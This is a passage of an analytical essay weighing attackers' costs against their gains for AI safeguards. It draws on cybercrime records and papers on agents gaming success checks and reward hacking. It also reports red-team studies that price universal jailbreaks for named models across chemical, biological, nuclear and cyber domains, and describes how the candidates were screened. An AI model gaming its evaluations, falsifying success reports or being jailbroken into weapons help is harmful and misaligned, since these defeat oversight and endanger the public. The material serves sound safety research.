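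Preventing such manipulation entirely can greatly reduce the model's benefit to the raters as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. They prove that, in the worst case, any such method gives the group at most 1/k of the best achievable benefit, where k is the number of raters, so ten raters might get only a tenth. They avoid this result by adding an assumption about the range of behaviour that the model can learn. A method based on the median of the raters' estimated preferences then leaves each rater little to gain from lying, and gets close to the best result as the numbers of raters and samples grow. Developers might accept a little manipulation in return for a much better model, but they would need to know how much harm that manipulation could do.

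### Several attackers after one prize

So far each attacker has acted alone. If several want the same prize, such as first place on a leaderboard, it might seem that their combined spending could exceed what the prize is worth. Economists study this with the lottery contest, usually associated with Gordon Tullock, in which each person's chance of winning equals his share of everyone's spending. A contestant who spends x while his rivals together spend X maximises

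V x / (x + X) − x.

With n identical contestants, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

V (n − 1) / n.

For a prize of $10,000, two contestants spend $2,500 each, or $5,000 together. Ten contestants spend $900 each, or $9,000 together, and make an average profit of $100 each. As more contestants join, total spending rises towards the value of the prize, V, but does not exceed it.

Other contest rules change the fraction of the prize's value that contestants spend. In *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a parameter τ sets how strongly higher spending improves a contestant's odds, with τ = 1 for the ordinary lottery. When τ is 2 or more, contestants together spend the prize's whole value on average. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) recounts that Tullock's own tables include cases where the formula gives total spending above the prize's value. If contestants can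 decline to enter, which those cases leave out, their total spending can't exceed the prize's value on average, although it may on a particular occasion if they choose their bids at random. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total effort also stays below the prize's value in contests fought over several rounds.

The spending cap therefore still holds when attackers compete. But someone always wins the lottery contest, so if a win by any attacker causes the same harm, the defender loses L no matter how many compete.

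The cost of effort doesn't affect the contestants' total spending either. If false votes cost $1 each, ten rivals for a $10,000 prize buy 9,000 of them. At one cent each, they still spend $9,000 but buy 900,000 votes, which will corrupt a ranking far more. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) proves a similar result for people who pay to look better than their rivals. Under a standard assumption about costs, people produce less of a signal when it is harder to produce, but they spend the same share of their gain on it.

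The contest result applies only when one person's success prevents the others from succeeding. Thousands of people can use the same jailbreak at once, and each gets an answer. Their combined spending is then limited by the sum of their Vs, which may itself have no clear limit.

### A bound on how often a metric is gamed

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, offers a more optimistic result. It concerns personal AI agents that report whether they have succeeded and receive a bonus if they have. Several checks examine each report. If check k catches a false claim with probability s_k, and the checks are independent, then Su's bound is

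gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

Three checks that each catch 90% of false claims together let through 0.1%. The proof assumes that an agent gains nothing from a false claim if any check catches it, so the agent can gain only from false claims that escape every check.

The formula contains no term for the size of a loss. If an agent makes 10,000 claims, at most ten false ones get through on average. The total harm is $1,000 if each does $100 of harm, and $100 million if each does $10 million. An attacker who can choose which claims to falsify will prefer the valuable ones, so the average harm per claim is a poor guide to the harm from false claims.

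The bound limits how often false claims get through, measured as a share of all claims made. Su defines the gaming rate differently, as the false share of claimed successes, which can be much higher. If an agent made only false claims, 0.1% of them would pass, and every claim that passed would be false.

The assumptions are also less plausible for outsiders. An outsider caught by a check may lose only a disposable account, and he can open another. At a 0.1% success rate, 1,000 independent attempts give him a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The checks may also not be independent of each other. If whatever fools one of the three also fools the others, they let through 10% of attempts instead of 0.1%. Su accepts that the independence assumption fails if an agent can influence which check it faces.

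Su's experiments leave it unclear how well the bound works. In a simulation, the full system of checks and incentives reduced gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%. In 240 runs with two real language models, the rate of false claims was at most 1.7% in all four conditions, including those without the new system, so there was almost no gaming to prevent.

Nor is the chance of detection a fixed number. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's theory to a model in training and an auditor that decides whether to check its answers. Auditing costs something, so the auditor does less of it when violations are rare. At the point where neither side wants to change its behaviour, the auditor checks with probability

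gain from misbehaving / penalty if caught.

If the penalty is ten times the gain, the auditor checks 10% of answers. Doubling the penalty halves this to 5% but doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour, because that rate depends only on what the auditor gains and loses. This balance is not generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust both sides' rewards during training. On programming tasks, their method reduced a small model's hallucinations by up to 52%. A company that reviews suspicious accounts is similarly tempted to check less when little seems wrong.

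### Gaming that grows with the number of tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a much darker conclusion about the model in training. They argue that as an AI agent gets more tools, its gaming of the evaluation grows "structurally and without bound". They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
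- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- Each new tool adds dimensions of its own and further ones through its interactions with other tools.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent puts too little effort into dimensions that nobody scores. Under the fifth, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero.

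This proves that coverage shrinks, but not that the loss grows without limit. Quality in the model can't fall below zero, so the loss from any given system is at most the value of the best output it could have produced. Lower coverage also doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss. The agent in the model gives some weight to the designer's true goal, and the evaluation score adds extra weight to the dimensions it covers. If the evaluation covered nothing, there would be no extra weight and no distortion.

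As an example within the model, suppose that all dimensions matter equally, that quality rises with the square root of effort, and that scoring a dimension triples the agent's weight on it. With five of ten dimensions scored, the designer loses about 11% of the best achievable value. With one of a hundred scored, the designer loses about 2%. Wang and Huang's conclusion would be better supported for an agent that puts almost no weight on anything except its score, because such an agent would neglect nearly everything else.

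The axioms about quality, evaluation and tools describe the system under attack, so they also apply when the attacker is an outsider. A filter for an agent with fifty tools must cover many more combinations than a filter for a chatbot, and an outsider can search for the ones it misses. The axiom that effort responds to the evaluation applies in a weaker form. An attacker can learn from which requests the filter refuses, but he is pursuing his own goal and needn't care about the score.

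Outsiders also have finite resources, but unlike the trained agent, they spend their own and can choose not to attack. The result shows that the evaluation they face will have gaps, but whether they look for those gaps depends on c and V.

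## Records of computer crime: few weaknesses exploited, losses far above criminals' income

If attackers weigh costs against gains, they should leave most of a system's weaknesses alone, because most aren't worth the work. Ordinary computer crime is the best place to check this, because security firms have recorded millions of attacks and researchers have estimated what criminals earn and what everyone else loses.

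### Attackers reuse old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) point out in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws then listed in public databases. Security standards nevertheless advise companies to fix every severe flaw, as though each will eventually be exploited. They argue this is because writing a reliable exploit takes a lot of skilled work, while keeping an old one running costs next to nothing, so attackers put off the work for as long as the old exploit brings in enough money. This explanation covers "mass attackers", who hit large numbers of ordinary machines, but not the specialised groups that study one valuable target and build an attack for it.

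The central calculation in their model is simple. Suppose an attacker already has an exploit, and a new one would let him into n further machines. Each machine earns him g per day until its owner patches it. If owners patch at a rate λ and the attacker discounts future income at a rate δ, the new exploit brings in

g n / (λ + δ),

and it is worth writing only if this exceeds its cost C. For example, if owners take six months to patch 90% of machines, an average machine stays open for about 80 days. At one cent a day, that makes about 80 cents per machine, so an exploit that costs $50,000 to write has to open up about 63,000 new machines.

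Anyone who still runs a version of a program with two flaws is already exposed to the exploit for the first, so n for a second exploit is close to zero. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use only one exploit per version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait more than 100 days before adding a new exploit.

They tested this on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They extracted the data in July 2013. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million records, each giving an earlier attack, a later attack and the number of days between them. The data contained only 1,573 distinct signatures (the patterns by which the software recognises an attack), and the researchers dropped 112 of these because each could refer to more than one flaw.

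In all four categories of software, the later attack most often targeted the same flaw as the earlier one. Attacks that moved to a different flaw in the same version were predicted to be the rarest. This held for browser plug-ins, but the result for servers was unclear, and the data on office software contained no attacks that moved to a different flaw in the same program. The Internet Explorer result seemed to contradict the prediction, but the researchers traced it to a single pair of flaws in version 7. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the variables renamed, so the second took almost no work to write, and attackers used both.

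Attackers were also slow to switch to new flaws. A later attack was more likely to target the old flaw than a new one until about 800 days had passed, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

Another possible explanation is that only a few people can write good exploits, and they have no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because several sellers compete in the underground markets, but they can't rule it out. Their regressions explain only about 13% of the variation in how many machines suffered a given pair of attacks, so much of it depends on other factors. Signature-based software also misses attacks it doesn't recognise, which may make attackers look more conservative than they are. In the data, attackers behave as if work were costly, as we would expect from the spending cap, but nobody observed what they spent, so the data don't directly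 compare anyone's budget with his V.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that the traditional model of security can't describe two billion internet users. That model has one defender and one attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Even with two million attackers, each would have a thousand users to deal with. Most people ignore most security advice, yet most of them are not robbed every day.

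An attack can continue only if its average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds its cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Sending a fraudulent email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, so everyone needs protection against attacks of that kind. But Herley argues that most types of attack take some effort for each victim, so the attacker has to choose victims well.

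Suppose a fraction d of the population is worth attacking, and the attacker needs a fraction T of his attacks to pay off. He picks victims by some visible sign, such as their job or postcode. When d is small, he makes a profit only if

(share of good targets with the sign) / (share of bad targets with the sign) ≥ T / d.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The sign he uses to pick targets must then be about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Herley notes that even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among those who don't. With an equally accurate test, the attacker would need at least one person in about 280 to be worth attacking. He could attack only the most promising people, but he would then miss most of the good targets,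 more than 99% of them in one of Herley's examples.

Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley and Dinei Florêncio concluded that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

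Herley advises defenders to stop treating every possible attack as a threat to everyone. They can neglect attacks that take effort for each victim if good targets are rare, hard to recognise or hard to turn into money. They can also make good targets harder to pick out, for example by creating fake bank accounts that waste the attacker's time. This advice is sensible for theft, although Herley's estimates of how rare good targets are come mostly from judgement, not measurement. He says the argument fails if attacks cost nothing or the prize is unlimited, because defenders must then block every attack.

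An attack that doesn't pay can still do a lot of harm. Herley gives the example of the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley argues that they would probably have found it very hard to make money from what they had. If he is right, V was close to zero in financial terms despite the harm to Honan.

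### What criminals earn and what everyone else pays

To compare gains with losses across many crimes, one has to decide what to count. Anderson and colleagues use four categories:

- Criminal revenue is what the criminals take in, before their expenses.
- Direct losses fall on the victim, and include the money stolen and the time spent sorting out the mess.
- Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists at all, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds.
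- Defence costs include filters, antivirus software and police, and also the nuisance of losing a real message to a spam filter.

The cost to society is the sum of the last three. It excludes criminal revenue because the victim's direct losses already include the stolen money.

Their most striking example is a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, which sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. A third of that, in line with the botnet's share of spam, is about $330 million, or about 120 times what its owners earned. Removing the botnet would not necessarily have saved $330 million, because email providers would still have needed their filters for the other two thirds of spam.

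This figure is also not quite the externality ratio r, because it consists entirely of defence costs, whereas L is the harm done by successful attacks. Defenders choose how much to spend and on what, and Anderson and colleagues think they choose badly. They argue that society should spend less on antivirus software and much more on arresting criminals.

The study's figures for infected home computers come closer to L. About 1.1 million British households had a machine in a botnet at some point in 2010, and the study estimates that clean-up cost British users roughly $500 million, or about $450 per affected household. A botnet's operator earned at most 50 cents per machine per year. That would make r about 900, though this is only a rough estimate.

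The clean-up figure goes back to a consumer survey that Anderson and colleagues call highly questionable. The 50 cents also doesn't include money earned by people who rented the botnets to commit fraud.

The ratio also differs greatly between crimes. For tax and welfare fraud, defence and enforcement cost much less than the criminals take. For payment card fraud, defence costs roughly match the losses, but the business lost through fear of fraud is worth several times as much. For crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software, indirect and defence costs are at least ten times what the criminals earn.

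Crimes that don't involve computers can also cause losses far above the criminal's income. Anderson and colleagues cite British government figures from 2005 in which the average robbery earns the robber £109 but costs £483 in health services, £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress. Including the stolen money, that is about £43 of loss for every pound gained. Two thirds of that loss is distress, which their own estimates for computer crime mostly leave out because it is hard to measure.

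The same project repeated the exercise in 2019, in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. By then about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, though it had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Fraud through hacked or faked business email and crimes involving cryptocurrencies had become significant. The researchers' summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, adds ransomware to the new crimes and reports a fall in crimes that infringe intellectual property. But the overall pattern had hardly changed. The newer computer crimes still cost a typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defences against the infrastructure behind them and behind payment fraud cost tens of dollars.

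### Measured externality ratios

Rao and Reiley, who estimated a ratio of about 100 for spam, also calculated the ratio for two other activities. One is driving, where the benefit is the value of the journey and the cost is mainly pollution. A manuscript of their paper gives ranges, and press coverage of the journal version gives single figures.

| Activity | Ratio in the manuscript | Cost to others in the journal version | Gain in the journal version | Resulting ratio |
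|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.03 to 0.4 | 5 cents per mile | 60 cents per mile | 0.08 |
| Car theft | 7 to 30 | $10 billion a year | $1 billion a year | 10 |
| Spam | 56 to 188 | $20 billion a year | $200–300 million a year | 67 to 100 |

The journal figures all fall within the manuscript's ranges, but the versions differ on some points. The *New Statesman*'s account of Rao and Reiley's article gives spammers' revenue as $300 million instead of $200 million. It also quotes a passage that calls the $20 billion a worldwide total, not a cost to Americans alone. If that is right, there is no reason to think the worldwide ratio is higher than 100. The journal figures also make spam's ratio seven to ten times that of car theft, not three times.

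The ratio also depends on which costs are included. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year* (dotat.at) says the published chart counts only direct costs to users, of $14–18 billion. Dividing that by $200–300 million gives a ratio of 47 to 90. This ratio is closer to r as defined here because it excludes spending on defence.

The largest input to Rao and Reiley's estimate of losses from spam is a guess about how long people take to deal with an unwanted email. They assumed five seconds per message and a wage of $25 an hour, according to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) by the economist Joshua Gans, who discussed their paper at a conference. Each message then costs its reader about 3.5 cents, or $14 billion a year in total. Gans asked around and thought one second more likely, which cuts the $14 billion to $2.8 billion. The other main input, $6.5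 billion for anti-spam technology, was also a rough estimate, and Gans notes that some of this money is income for security firms.

Using Gans's one second lowers the total cost from $20.5 billion to $9.3 billion. If spammers earn $300 million, the ratio of cost to earnings then falls from 68 to 31, or to about 9 if we also leave out the technology. So the figure of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but only a much larger error would bring the ratio down to one.

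Surveys of victims can exaggerate losses, as Florêncio and Herley explain in an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so large exaggerations aren't offset by equally large errors in the other direction. Scaling up the results then multiplies the errors. If a survey of 5,000 people represents 200 million, each reported dollar counts 40,000 times, and one person who invents a $25,000 loss adds $1 billion to the national total. Estimates of r that rely on such surveys are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Spam's ratio depends less on them because its revenue figures come from researchers who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations.

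The spending cap is still useful against spam. Sending a million messages cost only $20 to $50 in 2012, and Rao and Reiley thought that many campaigns would stop if the merchants' costs rose. They suggested pressuring the banks that process the payments, and a colleague proposed flooding the merchants with fake orders. Because spammers earn so little, a small extra cost could put many of them out of business and save everyone else far more than the spammers lose.

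### Ransomware

More recent figures are available for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *The State of Ransomware 2025* (Sophos, 2025), a security company's survey of organisations in 17 countries, reports an average ransom payment of $1.0 million and an average recovery cost of $1.5 million, excluding the ransom. A victim who pays therefore loses about $2.5 million while the criminals gain $1 million, so r is about 2.5.

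Some victims refuse to pay but still have to rebuild their systems. If a fraction q of victims pay, and recovery costs the same either way, then

r = 1 + 1.5 / q.

If half of the victims pay, r is 4, and if a quarter pay, it is 7. These ratios are low compared with spam's, probably because the criminals negotiate directly with the victim for a share of what the damage is worth to him. The true ratios may be even lower, because a few very large payments could make the mean payment much higher than $1.0 million. Sophos also found that 52% of payments were for $1 million or more, which suggests that the $1.0 million figure is a median.

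*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, a report by the analysis firm Chainalysis based on records of cryptocurrency payments, finds that ransomware payments fell by about 8% in 2025, to $820 million, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%. Revenue per claimed attack therefore fell by almost 40%. If the average attack did as much damage as before, r, the ratio of damage to criminals' income, rose by about 60%. Gangs may exaggerate their claims, but a rise in r is plausible because a victim's refusal to pay reduces the criminals' income without undoing the damage.

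Chainalysis puts the median payment at nearly $60,000, about a seventeenth of Sophos's figure. Sophos's survey probably reached larger organisations, so dividing its recovery costs by Chainalysis's payments would not give a reliable ratio. The gap also shows how uncertain the payment figures are, even though they are better documented than recovery costs.

### From computer crime to AI proxies

Computer criminals behave much as the spending cap predicts, but their income is a poor guide to how much others lose. The second finding is more robust, since r is above one in every estimate for crime here, even those with the most sceptical inputs. The damage cap would need a known upper limit on r, but the estimates range from about 2.5 to the hundreds, depending on the crime and on which losses and income are counted.

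The evidence that attackers skip most weaknesses may not apply to AI, because it depends on new exploits taking a lot of work to write. Allodi and colleagues note that, in their model, an attacker would exploit every weakness if writing exploits took no work. Rewording a known jailbreak takes little work, much like renaming the variables in the Internet Explorer exploit.

Herley's arithmetic also looks different for a hosted chatbot. He had in mind many victims and few attackers, so most victims go unnoticed. A popular chatbot is a single, well-known target that any of its users can attack, so attackers don't need to search for a worthwhile victim and the provider can't rely on being overlooked.

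Turning access into money is still hard for some attackers. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write convincing emails still needs victims who reply and a money mule to move the funds, so the jailbreak may be worth little to him. But someone who wants a forbidden answer has it as soon as the jailbreak works, and false votes directly raise the ranking of the company that buys them.

Of these crimes, spam is probably the closest match for false ratings and votes, because each costs very little to produce and does a little harm to many people. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon has no counterpart in these records. The ratios are averages over common crimes, most of which do modest damage, so they provide almost no information about a rare event with an enormous L.

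## Tests of AI safeguards: what it costs to defeat them and what that is worth

Testers can measure C for an AI safeguard, a figure that crime records don't contain, by attacking the models and adding up the costs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak for each of four flagship models: xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

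### How the test worked

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half openly state a harmful aim. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, ask for technical information that has little use except to do harm.

The team then built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of the candidates, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose the combinations for the other 500.

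The team tested candidates in stages because trying every candidate on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each one on eight requests per domain, and this stage alone took 240,000 tests across the four models. If a candidate got harmful help from a model on at least half of the eight, the team tried it on 24 new requests in that domain. If it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. A candidate that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

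A language model graded the answers on whether they were specific and relevant, but not on whether they were correct. The team compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the grader passed 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The report therefore probably undercounts jailbreaks and overstates the price of each.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

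The random candidates included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on each model by these numbers to get about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They therefore spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini in total, so the difference in cost per jailbreak comes mostly from how often candidates worked rather than from the cost of testing them.

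Of the expert's 500 candidates, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random candidates. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An average over dozens of jailbreaks isn't quite what an attacker would pay, because he needs only one and wants to be sure that it is reliable. The report therefore includes a second estimate. It imagines an attacker who takes candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the survivors on 103, and stops at the first that passes. (A sample of 103 is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably.) His expected bill is

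c × (8 + 95s) × (1/w) × D,

where c is the price of one query, s is the share of candidates that survive the screen, w is the share that pass both tests, and D is a correction for near-duplicates. If ten successful candidates are all small variations on one idea, the model has fewer separate weaknesses than the count suggests, and D raises the price to allow for this.

Suppose a query costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates survive the screen and 1% pass both tests. An average candidate then takes 17.5 queries, or 35 cents, and the attacker goes through about 100 of them, for $35. If D is 2, the estimate is $70. For the real models, Timm and colleagues obtained these figures:

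| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

Without the cheap first screen, the median price the attacker pays across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

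FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain. The report supports a weaker claim, since a jailbreak counts towards the $58 figure if it is universal in just one domain, and no random candidate was universal for Grok in biology. The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, whereas the second estimate is $206. The dollar amounts depend on the method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all the report's checks.

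The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need to try more than 330 on average. The true cost could be far higher, and the pool may contain no universal jailbreak. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on the two weaker models. It depends on how much testing the team did, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

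### What the prices leave out

These prices cover only the queries, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, including the collection of techniques, the test requests and the automatic grader. Anyone without them would have to spend time building something similar, and a few days of a skilled person's time cost more than $278. Timm and colleagues say that, for such attackers, the figures show which models are harder to break but not how much breaking them would cost. The formula also leaves out the cost of accounts that the provider closes.

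The report also leaves out adaptive attacks, in which a program keeps changing its attempts in response to what the model does. These cost more to run but can succeed where fixed attempts fail. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one against three earlier Claude models, and 92–100% of its harmful biology requests got past the company's filter. The absence of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 is therefore evidence only about fixed attempts from one toolkit, and a well-funded attacker would not use only those.

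The difficulty of defeating safeguards can also be measured in expert time. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reports in a talk that getting past safeguards took about five hours of work for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though every system was eventually defeated. At $100 an hour, seven hours of work costs $700, which is more than the Grok and Gemini prices in the table for every domain except biology. Davies also found that a model's ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance, and he credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

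### Shopping among providers

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so when several models would serve his purpose equally well, he faces only the lowest price among them. In July 2026, someone who wanted a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons and didn't mind which of the four models he used faced a price of about $102, the price for xAI's model, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on safeguards. If xAI had matched Google, the price would have risen to $307. It would have passed $14,200 only if xAI and Google had both matched Anthropic and OpenAI, and no fifth provider had offered something similar for less.

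According to the announcement, an attacker who tries several models may give up or attract the attention of security staff. But he needs to succeed with only one of them.

But if one model can do what the others can't, the attacker compares V − C for each model. Suppose a job would earn him $20,000 with the strongest model and $500 with a weaker one, and that jailbreaks for the two cost $14,200 and $58. He would net $5,800 from the strong model and $442 from the weak one, so he attacks the strong one. If its developer raises the cost of a jailbreak above $19,558, he switches to the weak model and can do much less with it. The developer's spending then protects the public from harm that only its own model makes possible.

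This kind of protection doesn't last long. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without resistance but was much weaker at them than the leading American models. An attacker who needs only Kimi K3's abilities doesn't have to pay for a jailbreak.

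The weakest provider can also change. The security company F5 runs a different test. Its August results, in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), agreed with FAR.AI's ranking, with Claude Fable 5 entering at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* include newer models and rank Grok 4.7 High third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Neither F5's rankings nor Gray Swan's success rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon give the dollar cost of defeating a safeguard.

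### How much of the model's ability survives

Whether any of these prices deters an attacker depends on V, which researchers have studied much less directly. A jailbreak is worth little if the model then gives bad answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as

(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. Few people can judge whether a recipe for a bomb is any good, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the results. The worst loss was 92%. At that rate, a model that normally gets 94% of school mathematics problems right gets fewer than 8% right. Yet some jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and a jailbreak's success at getting answers didn't predict how good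 the answers were.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. But a year later, Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. With the adaptive attack that got past Anthropic's filter, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since the earlier comparison used three sizes of one 2024-generation model, Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

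The losses were larger for work that needs reasoning. Averaged over the models, they were 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary trial where the model carried out a task by itself, the average loss was 40%. Small losses at each step of a task can add up to a large one. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job 35% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, it completes the job only 16% of the time.

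So a developer can't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on it. But their study covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and current filters now block most of the 28 jailbreaks. It also measures only the share of a model's ability that survives a jailbreak, and a model that keeps 98% of its ability still can't help with a task it couldn't help with before.

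### What an unrestricted model is worth to a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether an unrestricted model helps at all. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which is roughly the access a perfect jailbreak would give.

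In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, though, and finished one task about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. In a statistical model that combines the results of all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by an estimated 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. This gives a rough V, because someone who would pay W for success should pay up to W times the increase in his chance of success. If that chance starts at 6.6%, a factor of 1.32 adds about 2.1 percentage points and a factor of 2.35 adds about 8.9. For a person who would pay $1 million for success,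 access to the AI is worth about $21,000, or $89,000 at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, AI lowers the chance of success, so access is worth nothing.

This calculation is rough. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most novices don't have, and completing the tasks falls far short of building a weapon. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial also doesn't show how much the models would help trained biologists, who might ask better questions or might not need the help.

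### Bounties

Developers offer money for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but had only five questions. In July 2026 the company doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that work on a wide range of requests, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

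These sums show what a developer will pay to learn of a weakness. The amount presumably depends on the harm the developer hopes to avoid and on what skilled testers charge, and neither measures what a criminal would gain.

A bounty may be better evidence about C. If qualified people could find a universal jailbreak with a few hundred dollars' worth of work, OpenAI would have to pay out constantly and have little reason to raise the reward. But the company may have doubled the reward because the safeguards had improved, because the newer model was more dangerous, or because too few people had applied. The published terms don't state how many people tried or how many succeeded. A prize for only the first finder also justifies less effort than its size suggests. With ten equally able contestants, each has a 10% chance of winning $25,000, so none should spend more than $2,500.

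Anyone who sells or uses a jailbreak instead of reporting it also gives up the bounty, so a $50,000 bounty could persuade a profit-seeker to report a jailbreak unless it was worth more than that to him. This works only for people who expect the company to pay them. OpenAI selects its participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and according to the forum post, outsiders can't see which submissions to OpenAI's general safety programme succeed, or why. A fraudster with no professional record would probably not apply.

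### A fraudster and a weapon-seeker

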